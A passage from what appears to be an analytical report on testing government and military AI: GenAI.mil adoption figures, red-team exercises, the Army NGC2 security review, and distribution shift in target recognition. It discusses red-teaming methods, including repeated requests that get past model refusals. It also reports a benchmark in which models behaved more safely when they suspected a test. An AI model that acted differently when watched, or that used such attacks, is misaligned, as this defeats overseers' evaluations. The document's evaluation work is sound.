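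*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared the same week, and its headline figure cannot be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. Mazol's total was most likely out of date, as officials had been giving the same number since July. Even if two million people used the platform that week, fewer may have used it on any given day.

The starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. Michael said this was the number of AI users in December 2025, shortly before the launch, but NIPRGPT alone had reportedly attracted about 700,000 people by then. Mazol gave the same figure for January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office. That date fits better, because NIPRGPT could have grown from tens of thousands of users to several hundred thousand during 2025. Michael's date could be right only if the 80,000 were regular users, in which case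 the figure should not be compared with a cumulative total. Growth to 1.5 million is almost nineteenfold from 80,000 but only about twofold from 700,000.

If 700,000 people had already used a chatbot at work, the department could have used their experience to estimate error rates before it launched GenAI.mil. Those estimates would have been a better starting point than none, though the department would have needed to adjust them because Gemini was a different model and Hegseth's order brought in people who would never have volunteered.

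### User-built agents and new models

By April 2026, two weeks after the department released software for making agents, its staff had created 100,000 of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) still gave a figure of over 100,000, although CDAO had written of hundreds of thousands in June.

Each agent combines a model with particular instructions, and often with particular documents, so testing the model alone provides little evidence of how the agent will perform. An agent that answers questions about travel rules may fail because someone gave it last year's rules. Testing 100,000 agents for one hour each would occupy 50 full-time employees for a year. The department could reasonably test only the few that matter, but it would first have to know what each one does. An employee who builds an agent to recommend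 penalties in disciplinary cases could unintentionally create what OMB memorandum M-25-21 defines as a high-impact use.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. Users can now put the same question to models from three companies, which may fail on different questions. OpenAI plans to add features over time, and the Pentagon wants new commercial models on its networks within 30 days of their public release. Any error rate measured for Gemini in the spring would describe only part of what staff were using by the autumn.

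### Safety evidence before and after the expansion

All three products have clearance for Impact Level 5, the department's security standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The clearance is evidence about the risk of stored data being exposed, but it does not measure how often a model misstates a regulation or invents a source. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in the model and the platform and includes a promise not to train the company's public or commercial models on the department's data, but it contains no test results.

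DefenseScoop reports that soon after the launch, experts and users raised concerns about leaks, adversaries who might corrupt a model's training data, and an apparent lack of rigorous evaluation and training before Hegseth's order. Some staff said older military chatbots had been more capable or more secure. The department's reply gave few details about how people were using the platform or how the department was addressing the risks.

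Since then, officials have released mostly totals and anecdotes. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, described a shorthanded team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and judged it the best in five years. Michael said that such a report might take five hours instead of 200. Neither explained how anyone had checked the contents, and five hours leaves little time to verify a document that once took weeks. Glassman also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains in efficiency, and compared the problem to measuring the benefit of replacing typewriters with word processors. That comparison is fair for productivity, but a chatbot can also add false statements to a report, which a word processor does not do, so an agency that adopts one has a new kind of error to count.

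As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public audit, error rate or incident count for GenAI.mil. The department has published some results from a red-team exercise on chatbots in military medicine, but that exercise predates the platform. Internal evaluations may exist. The lack of publicly reported incidents is weak evidence either way, because the department does not have to list its AI uses and reporters would rarely learn of an invented fact in an internal memo.

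### The case for giving everyone access

The strongest reason for a fast rollout is that many employees were already using AI. According to SOAA, Emilia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official, said that some had probably been using it on their home computers and now had a more secure place to experiment. On this view, the department should compare GenAI.mil with the unapproved tools people would otherwise use, rather than with no AI use at all. Task Force Lima had reasoned the same way.

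The argument is persuasive about data leaks, but it covers only people who would have used unapproved tools. Suppose 300,000 employees had been using them and all switched to GenAI.mil. The other 1.4 million of its 1.7 million users would be new to AI at work. For them, the platform removes no earlier risk and adds the risk of relying on a wrong answer. The rollout's overall effect on the department's safety depends on the sizes of the two groups and the seriousness of the two kinds of harm. The department could estimate the sizes of the groups by surveying staff anonymously about unapproved tools before and after the launch, but no such survey was apparent.

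Michael also compared the platform to a web browser, which employees can misuse but the department controls through written policies. Such policies can deter misuse because users know when they are breaking them, but they are much less effective against errors, since a user who believes a false answer does not know it is wrong.

Training could help with errors, but by June 2026 only 50,000 people, one in 30 of the platform's users, had signed up for it, with others on a waiting list. There is also little evidence that training makes people safer. In Australia, 75% of staff who had received at least three kinds of training felt confident with Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had received one kind. At the British trade department, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied. Neither trial measured whether trained staff caught more mistakes, and confident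 users might well check less.

Michael also offered reassurance that GenAI.mil serves the "average employee" and not troops in combat, which limits the harm of a single error for now. But Mazol said in September that the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. Their documents differ from those on the unclassified network, and fewer people are allowed to check the answers, so the experience of people who use GenAI.mil to draft job descriptions would be poor evidence of its performance on those networks.

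If the department had checked the answers to all 57 million prompts that the platform had handled by May and found no serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 19 million. The prompt count by itself, like Replicator's count of deliveries, leaves the rate unknown. If one in every 1,000 answers had contained a serious error, the same prompts would have produced 57,000 serious errors, and the user totals would have been the same. GenAI.mil keeps users' chat histories, so the department could still have experts check the answers in a random sample of past conversations.

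## Red-team exercises and the search for misuse

Checking a random sample of GenAI.mil conversations would help the department estimate how often the platform gives wrong answers. It would be a poor way to find misuse, because few employees try to misuse an office tool and those who do may disguise it. A small pilot is even less likely to reveal misuse. Red-team exercises fill this gap by having testers act as hostile users and deliberately try to misuse the tool.

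### Why misuse rarely appears in a pilot

Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse a tool. If an agency picks n people at random for a pilot, the chance that the group includes at least one such user is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| People with access | Chance of at least one misuser | Expected number of misusers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1.7 million | Almost 100% | 170 |

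If one user in 10,000 were a misuser, a pilot of 500 people would include none about 19 times in 20, while a platform with as many users as GenAI.mil would have about 170. By the rule of three, an agency would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one.

In real pilots, managers choose the participants and supervise them more closely, which lowers the chance further. If this excludes or deters nine in ten potential misusers, the chance that a pilot of 500 includes one falls to about 0.5%. A misuser who did take part would still have to act during the few months of the trial, and someone would have to notice.

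Outside attackers are even harder to sample in a pilot, because a chatbot with 500 users is hardly worth attacking. An attacker has much more to gain once the chatbot can search a whole department's documents, even if the software has not changed. Attackers also learn from one another, and a trick that one person discovers can reach thousands of others within days. Successful attacks therefore come in clusters, so statistical limits that assume independent failures do not apply.

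If each would-be misuser makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is

N · a · s,

where N is the number of users, a is the share who try, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. An ordinary pilot provides almost no evidence about a or s. A red team provides evidence about s, because its organizers tell everyone to try. In the example, 170 people would try to misuse the platform. If s were 20%, 34 of them would succeed, and if engineers used a red team's findings to cut s to 2%, only three or four would. But the testers' value of s holds only for attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge of the system, and a red team cannot estimate a at all.

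### The military medicine exercise

In the fall of 2024, CDAO and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations, held a crowdsourced red-team exercise on chatbots for military medicine. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), over 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. They compared three popular language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice, and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

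DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers who used fictional cases instead of patient records. The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias. A department spokesperson said the findings included demographic biases that could affect military healthcare, but shared little else and did not name the models afterwards.

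The department's public statements do not define a "finding", which could be one bad answer, a group of similar answers or a general weakness. They also do not break findings down by model, use or severity, so a summary that omits a drug allergy may count the same as one with a clumsy stereotype. The word "potential" suggests that experts had not confirmed every finding. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report explaining how the organizers counted or graded the results.

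The exercise was also only partly a search for misuse. The organizers asked participants to simulate real situations, such as summarizing a record or seeking clinical advice. This is a good way to find errors an honest doctor would encounter, but it is less likely to show what a dishonest one could do, such as having the chatbot invent symptoms to justify a prescription. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, red-teaming attracts people who want to engage with new technologies. These volunteers may differ from both reluctant users and attackers.

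The department promised benchmark datasets for testing future vendors and tools, and a playbook to help other defense organizations run similar exercises. In *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, Fox reports that Matthew Johnson, who led the program, called it "an essential pathfinder" for generating test data. The datasets could be more useful than the playbook because an agency can rerun the same cases whenever a developer updates a model. Neither appeared to be public by early December 2026, although the department may use them internally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated memo written after Hegseth became defense secretary, argues that the department still lacks standardized safety benchmarks for AI.

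It is also unclear what the department did with the findings. Seileen Mullen, then the acting assistant secretary for health affairs, said they would "play a crucial role" in shaping policy on AI in military medicine. Officials added that if the department fielded a tool for either use and the 2024 national security memorandum covered it, the tool would follow the required risk practices. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. In late 2025 the Defense Health Agency began a limited release of a tool that records and analyzes conversations. There is no apparent public evidence that the agency first tested this tool for the problems found in 2024.

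### Why a count of findings is not a rate

The 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, but the number of attempts is unknown. The share of requests that led to a finding would be one in five if each participant sent 20 requests, and one in 50 if each sent 200. Another week of testing would probably have added findings without any change in the models. A lower count in a later exercise could therefore mean that the models had improved or that the testers had less time.

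A count of bad answers is more informative when organizers also publish the number of attempts, as a smaller medical exercise shows. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at which 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried to provoke bad answers from versions of ChatGPT. Six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the results. The team ran 376 prompts on four versions and judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors. One gave November 30 as the due date for a patient whose last period had begun on September 1. Another was a letter disclosing a brain cancer diagnosis, drafted for a doctor to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace.

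The team published its prompts as a benchmark and used them to test GPT-4o, a model released after the event. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers to 20.4% of the prompts, compared with 16.5% for the older GPT-4. On 81 prompts, the oldest model answered acceptably but at least one newer model did not. These models are now out of date, but the result is a good reason to repeat a red-team test after every update, even when the new version is better overall.

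The participants wrote prompts that they hoped would cause trouble, so even with a known number of attempts, 20.1% is not the error rate to expect in a clinic. The figure also depends on what is counted. Of the 376 prompts, 178 (47%) produced an inappropriate answer from at least one of the four versions, but only 12 (3.2%) did so from all four.

The number of tries can matter more than the cleverness of the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines *attack success rates*, which usually measure the share of harmful requests that testers get a model to comply with. In one published comparison, the reported rates were 89% for a method that had 392 tries at each request and 31% for a method that had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the difference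 in tries makes it impossible to tell which method was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They tried each request 50 times, with a setting that made the answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialized techniques, although it judged success somewhat differently. An exercise in which busy clinicians try each idea once or twice could therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker would find within hours by using a simple script to repeat requests.

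Grading can distort comparisons too. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give a harmful answer to half of all attacks, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured attack success rates are still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers from the first and misses more harmful answers from the second. Definitions of harm also vary. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites research in which stricter criteria lowered the reported success rates of popular attacks. A comparison of three medical chatbots needs graders who apply the same standard to each, and the organizers should publish that standard.

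Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof". One confirmed case in which a chatbot reveals another patient's record shows that the failure is possible, and engineers can start to fix it without knowing how often it happens. An exercise that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, because the testers may not have thought of an attack that would work.

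Organizers can use a standard method, Good–Turing estimation, to estimate whether a search was nearly complete. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is roughly the share of findings whose kind has appeared only once. If 400 of 800 findings were the only ones of their kind, the next would have about an even chance of revealing a new problem, and the testers should continue. If only eight were, the chance would be about 1%. The estimate assumes that later testers resemble the earlier ones, so it would be of little use for predicting what a foreign intelligence service could find.

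The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot in 2024 that recorded more of this information. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Humane Intelligence organized the pilot's red team, which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make applications reveal television plots, suggest meals with forbidden ingredients or invent travel information. NIST (2025) describes a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it had taken. Other people used the applications normally, so the agency could compare the two kinds of use.

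Risk scores were sometimes higher with ordinary users than with red-teamers. On a ten-point scale of risk to validity and reliability, the example results for a television guide were 4.29 with ordinary users and 3.55 with red-teamers, while those for a meal planner were 2.80 and 3.39. These scores combine experts' labels with users' opinions and come from a small pilot, so they are only suggestive. Still, ordinary users may encounter more trouble than red-teamers do, since red-teamers concentrate on the failures they have in mind.

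NIST's assessors also struggled to agree on what counted as a violation. In one set of judgments, they found a violation in 29% of the clear verdicts and could not decide another 111 cases. In a smaller set that the agency had calibrated, the share was 18%.

Some models also recognize when they are being tested, so a staged exercise may understate the failure rate in real use. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark of AI models that control simulated robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of other hazardous episodes. However, such suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

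### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The clearest public example of a defense trial that exposed a misuse hazard is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that gives soldiers and commanders shared data, communications and AI tools. A security review identified the hazard. In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by Anduril to continue the prototype under an other transaction agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The Army called it a prototype, but it also served as a pilot because soldiers used it in exercises that informed the decision to expand.

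On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal memo that rated the early version "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a report based on Reuters' account, describes three main weaknesses:

- Any authorized user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
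- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security, including one with 25 serious flaws in its code.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected. He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

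A performance trial would have made the system look much better. In September 2025 Anduril published an account of a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions. According to the account, crews with the new system fired within seconds, while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. The system could be both faster and easy to misuse, and successful firing missions, however many, would not have shown who could read the classified files.

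Without logs of users' actions, staff would also have noticed almost no quiet misuse, such as copying files, however long the trial lasted. A clean record would therefore have been no evidence that users behaved honestly. A reviewer can inspect permissions and code to establish what a dishonest user could do, even if none took part in the trial.

The access weakness would have become more serious as the platform spread. At the earlier rate of one misuser in 10,000, a division with 10,000 accounts would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and that person could open everything because every account had full access.

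When the memo became public, the companies and the Army disputed how serious its concerns still were. Anduril said the memo described "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the concerns in normal development. Palantir, a data company on the team, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks. These replies are compatible with the memo, since weaknesses present in September could have been fixed by October. But they came from the people responsible for the system, and the public accounts give no results from an independent recheck of access controls and logging.

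The Army kept testing for ten months. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that an exercise in May 2026 included cyber and electronic attacks modeled on real threats, but does not report how many succeeded. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials now require code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before an application joins the platform, and security teams continue to scan it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This monitoring is a large improvement over a system without logs.

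Trials with soldiers also exposed a problem that a code scan would miss. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once. People often get around safeguards that slow them down, for example by leaving a device unlocked, so a security measure that is hard to use may give less protection.

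About 10,000 soldiers took part in a final exercise in the Mojave Desert in late July 2026. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports overheating equipment, frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data soldiers needed. Army leaders still declared the exercise a success and said they would begin delivering core parts of the platform to other units, though they might drop some components. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) names the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, as the next recipient.

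The security review did what a pilot's safeguards should do, identifying the hazard before wider delivery and giving engineers time to respond. Its value for later units depends on how often the Army repeats it. The platform now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army plans to keep adding and removing companies and to adapt the software to each formation. DefenseScoop also reports that officials and vendors expect later units to adopt the system faster than the first two divisions did. I Corps could therefore receive combinations of applications and permissions that nobody tested in Colorado or the Mojave, and there could be less time to find their weaknesses.

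## How accuracy changes when conditions differ from the trial

I Corps concentrates on the Pacific, so the Army's command platform will operate in different terrain, weather and radio interference there than it did in Colorado and the Mojave Desert. Engineers can measure the effect of such a change by testing an AI system in both familiar and new conditions. Sometimes the system scores nearly as well in the new conditions, but in several military and disaster-response tests it scored so much worse that the score from familiar conditions had no value as a forecast.

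### Three forms of distribution shift

*New inputs* are kinds of cases that were rare or absent in the trial. For example, a recognizer trained on desert footage may later receive images of snow or views from a steeper angle. The trial provides no estimate of the failure rate r(x) for those images.

A *new frequency of targets* changes p(x), the share of each kind of case, even if the objects look the same. For example, soldiers might test a detector on a range full of tanks and then use it to watch a road where nearly every vehicle is a farmer's truck.

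An *opponent who changes behavior* also alters p(x) but, unlike the weather, deliberately looks for the system's weaknesses. If an enemy learns that a detector misses tanks under netting, it will soon put netting on more of its tanks. The cases then shift toward those with the highest r(x), and the trial's average becomes too optimistic.

### Alarms when targets are rare

A detector has 95% *sensitivity* if it raises an alarm for 95% of real targets, and 95% *specificity* if it raises none for 95% of other objects. If q is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alarms that are correct is

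0.95q / (0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)).

The table applies this to 100,000 objects.

| Share of objects that are targets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector classifies 95% of objects correctly in every row, so its overall accuracy does not show the change. An operator who finds that five out of six alarms are false will probably start to dismiss alarms, including some real ones.

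Officials can do this calculation before fielding if the trial reported sensitivity and specificity separately and someone has estimated how common targets will be. If 1 object in 100 is a target and the army wants 95% of alarms to be correct, the detector must raise false alarms on no more than about 1 harmless object in 2,000, instead of 1 in 20. By the rule of three, testers would need to show it about 6,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm to support a rate that low. Range time is expensive, so trial organizers have good reason to set out plenty of targets, but they also need many harmless objects, such as ordinary trucks.

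### A changed viewing angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognizer. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find several missiles with a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence.

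This is one official's spoken summary, which gave no count of images or exact score for the original conditions. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the summary doesn't show which change reduced accuracy more. The inflated confidence scores may matter more than the low accuracy. A user who trusted them would expect about 100 errors in 1,000 detections, but there would be 750. An agency that had people check only the low-confidence detections could miss most of the errors.

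*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the effect of angle under much tighter control. The study used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and varied the *depression angle*, which is how steeply the radar points down. Every network learned from the same number of images. Random guessing would have been right 2.5% of the time.

| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
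|---|---|
| None (single training angle) | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

The last figure is close to the Air Force's 25%, but the tasks differ so much that this is probably a coincidence. One physical reason for the decline, according to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), is that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a target dominate its radar echo.

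Adding more training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a 15° gap, networks trained on one angle averaged 57.9% accuracy and those trained on three averaged 56.3%. Accuracy improved when the training set included images taken from close to the angle of use.

Armed forces often cannot get those images for the vehicles that matter most. Shaya also tested networks trained with images from the new angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a 45° gap, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The networks classified most of the missing vehicles as types they had seen from the new angle. An army with many pictures of its own trucks but few of the enemy's could face the same problem, and its system would tend to label enemy vehicles as familiar types.

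### Recognition by background

An image-recognition model can score well without using the object it is meant to identify. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in each image, trained a network on what was left, and still got 63.3% accuracy. The surroundings in those images differed by vehicle type, so the network could use the ground to guess the vehicle.

Networks that rely on clues in the background can fail in a new place. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles in two simple scenes and tested them in a factory area, an urban area and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8% when the networks saw only the vehicles, so the background had caused some of the errors. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images, had already identified background clutter as a possible cause, especially among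 trees.

In a pilot on one training range, a system could score well by recognizing the background instead of the vehicle if the same vehicles always stood on the same ground. Testers can easily check for this by covering the vehicle and seeing whether the system still names it correctly.

Training on more radar data did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background slightly more. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that newer models that combine images with text may do much worse under unusual lighting or viewpoints, even if they do well on familiar tests. *RemoteShield* (2026) says researchers have rarely studied how such models handle satellite and aerial images when both the picture and the wording of the question vary realistically.

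### Damage assessment in new regions

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. GAO reports that officials also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions not in its training data. The agency kept the vendor for another 12 months before retiring the tool. GAO gives no accuracy figures by region, so the expected drop is plausible but unmeasured.

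A similar system called CLARKE has had a more public test. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in May 2026 in which state and local agencies flew drones over sites in Florida and Missouri. CLARKE had assisted the response to two hurricanes in 2024, but those deployments had tested it on only four new aerial maps, and it had done poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania. The exercise added nine maps.

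The part of CLARKE that assesses buildings scored 0.834 on a measure that normally equals the share of buildings labeled correctly. Manzini and colleagues saw no obvious drop in Missouri and took this as evidence that CLARKE transfers well to new places. This evidence is weaker than the score suggests, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, and a program that marked every building as undamaged could have scored about 0.90. The exercise therefore shows that CLARKE raised fairly few false alarms in a new state, but it gives much less evidence about whether CLARKE would find damaged buildings there.

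CLARKE did much worse on roads. It marked 35.3% of their length as damaged, though inspection suggested that only about 5% was. Even if it caught every damaged stretch, only about 14% of the length it flagged would have been damaged. Because damage was rare, a given false alarm rate made a larger share of the flags wrong, as in the table of rare targets.

Much of the trouble came from the public maps used in the exercise, which often placed the road line slightly off center. CLARKE was trained on images in which the line ran down the exact center of the road. Shadows, dark road surfaces and trees caused further errors. A pilot team that corrected each map by hand could have hidden the main weakness until the agency stopped paying for the corrections.

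Manzini and colleagues consider exercises good tests of how people and equipment work together, but are less sure of their value for evaluating models. The drones mostly flew over industrial parks, public facilities and thinly populated land so that residents wouldn't be worried. In a real hurricane, responders would send them over neighborhoods first.

A new sensor can change which damage label counts as correct. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared labels people assigned from satellite and drone images and found that 29% of buildings had different labels. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) warns that models built for satellite images would lose accuracy on sharper drone images, and that shrinking the drone images to suit the models would distort how the damage looks. An agency that switches from satellites to drones therefore needs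 new reference labels as well as a new test.

### New users of a chatbot

A chatbot's inputs change when different people use it. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this using a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They trained small language models on requests and answers from one period, place or group of users, then tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of the same kind of model trained on data that matched the new setting, and another AI model judged which answer was better.

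Across 192 such changes, the model with the mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons on average. It lost 88% when the change was between groups of users, which differed in how early people had started using the chatbot and how often they used it. Pilot volunteers and later users of a government chatbot are likely to differ in the same ways.

A model can give an acceptable answer and still lose a comparison because the other answer was slightly better, so these percentages don't measure drops in accuracy. The models on GenAI.mil are also far larger than those in the study and learned from much more varied text, so the loss there is probably smaller. The study does give good reason to expect late adopters to ask different things, and an agency can check this by comparing samples of requests from before and after a rollout.

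### Jamming and opponents who adapt

*Closing the Loop*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that American drones with autonomous features, recently tested in the United States, were quickly lost over the forests of Kharkiv, Ukraine. Their vision software had trouble identifying objects and navigating above dense trees, and jamming of satellite navigation made this worse. The account comes from Ukrainian military representatives and does not give the number of flights or losses.

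Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* gives a similar account of about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones that Anduril sent early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 had addressed those problems.

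Conditions can also change after a trial because an adversary adapts. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite. The shell uses no AI, but its record is a clear example. Its hit rate in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russia adjusted its jamming, according to figures that Patt credited to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. The Washington Post cites confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the rate fell below 10% over months. The sources disagree about how fast the rate fell but agree that the shell lost most of its value.

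The shell's early trials need not have been flawed for its hit rate to fall later. Repeating them on an American range after the fall could have produced the original hit rate, because the shell had not changed. AI gives an opponent more to attack. Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that each side often finds a way to trick the other's models in less than a week, and that putting tires on top of a tank can be enough to confuse computer vision.

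A pilot can't include countermeasures that don't exist yet, so it should also measure how quickly the developer can respond to new ones. Patt said Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% efficiency, while those that waited for companies to do it struggled to reach 20%. The units may also have differed in other ways, such as skill. A trial could measure response time by introducing a new kind of jamming without warning and recording how many days pass before the drones work again. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, the US company Skydio sought Ukrainian feedback on its drones 17 times and developed one that changes frequency by itself when jammed.

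### Why a pilot cannot choose between equal scores

Systems that looked identical in a trial can also perform differently under new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but work differently inside. The equation a + b = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them.

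Suppose every enemy truck in a pilot is green and has six wheels. One model identifies the trucks by color and another by their wheels, and both get a perfect score. If the enemy then paints its trucks white for winter, the first model will miss them and the second will still identify them. Both models have the same overall failure rate R in the pilot because any kind of case with p(x) = 0 there drops out of the sum.

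D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices a computer makes during training. On the ordinary test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the degraded images. A larger classifier with much more training data was more accurate, but its copies also diverged.

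The team found the same pattern in medicine. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar types of camera, but their performance varied more on images from a type they hadn't been trained on. A hospital with that type of camera could not have used the original test scores to choose the best version.

These models are old, but Shaya's 2026 radar tests pose a similar problem for a buyer. Two quite different networks both scored 99.1% on a standard set of military vehicles, but only 16.8% and 22.8% in new scenes on a harder set. The official results for the harder set rank them in the opposite order. If small details of training can reverse the ranking, even a test in new scenes may not show which network is better.

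The same problem arises when a vendor retrains a model. The new version may score the same as the old one on the pilot's cases but behave differently elsewhere, so the agency has to rerun its tests in unfamiliar conditions as well as on those cases.

### Sampling conditions on purpose

Pilots are still useful because organizers can deliberately choose difficult conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) gives an eyewitness account of a four-day test in Alaska in June 2025, in which the Defense Innovation Unit jammed the navigation and communications of attack drones from two companies. One drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, and the other flew past its target and burned. By the end, both had hit something and were getting closer to their targets, but neither had performed well under jamming. The project's leader said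 it was too early to know why. Still, the trial exposed the problem before any military service bought the drones.

A good result under realistic conditions can carry over to combat. In June 2024 the US company Shield AI took its V-BAT drone to a test near Kyiv, where it withstood seven jammers at full power over two days, DroneXL (2024) reports. It later flew more than 60 miles through jammed airspace and found a surface-to-air missile system. Part of this account comes from the company, but Defense One (2024) obtained a Ukrainian military report that the drone had worked where others could not. The test was informative because it used the kind of interference that the drone would face in combat.

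Organizers should report results for each condition so each unit can weight them by its own mix of cases. If a recognizer makes errors in 2% of cases in open country and 20% in woodland, a unit with 10% of its cases in woodland and the rest in open country should expect an error rate of 3.8%.

Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three viewing angles and jamming on or off make 72 combinations of conditions. A pilot of 5,000 tasks would have about 69 for each combination. By the rule of three, no failures in those 69 tasks would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 4.3%. Testers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations that are most dangerous or least like the training data. In Shaya's experiments, networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or trained at 45° and tested at 30°, were 71% to 72% accurate, but no combination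 of training angles gave more than 42% accuracy at 60°. A tester with those results would use the next day's flights to test steep views.

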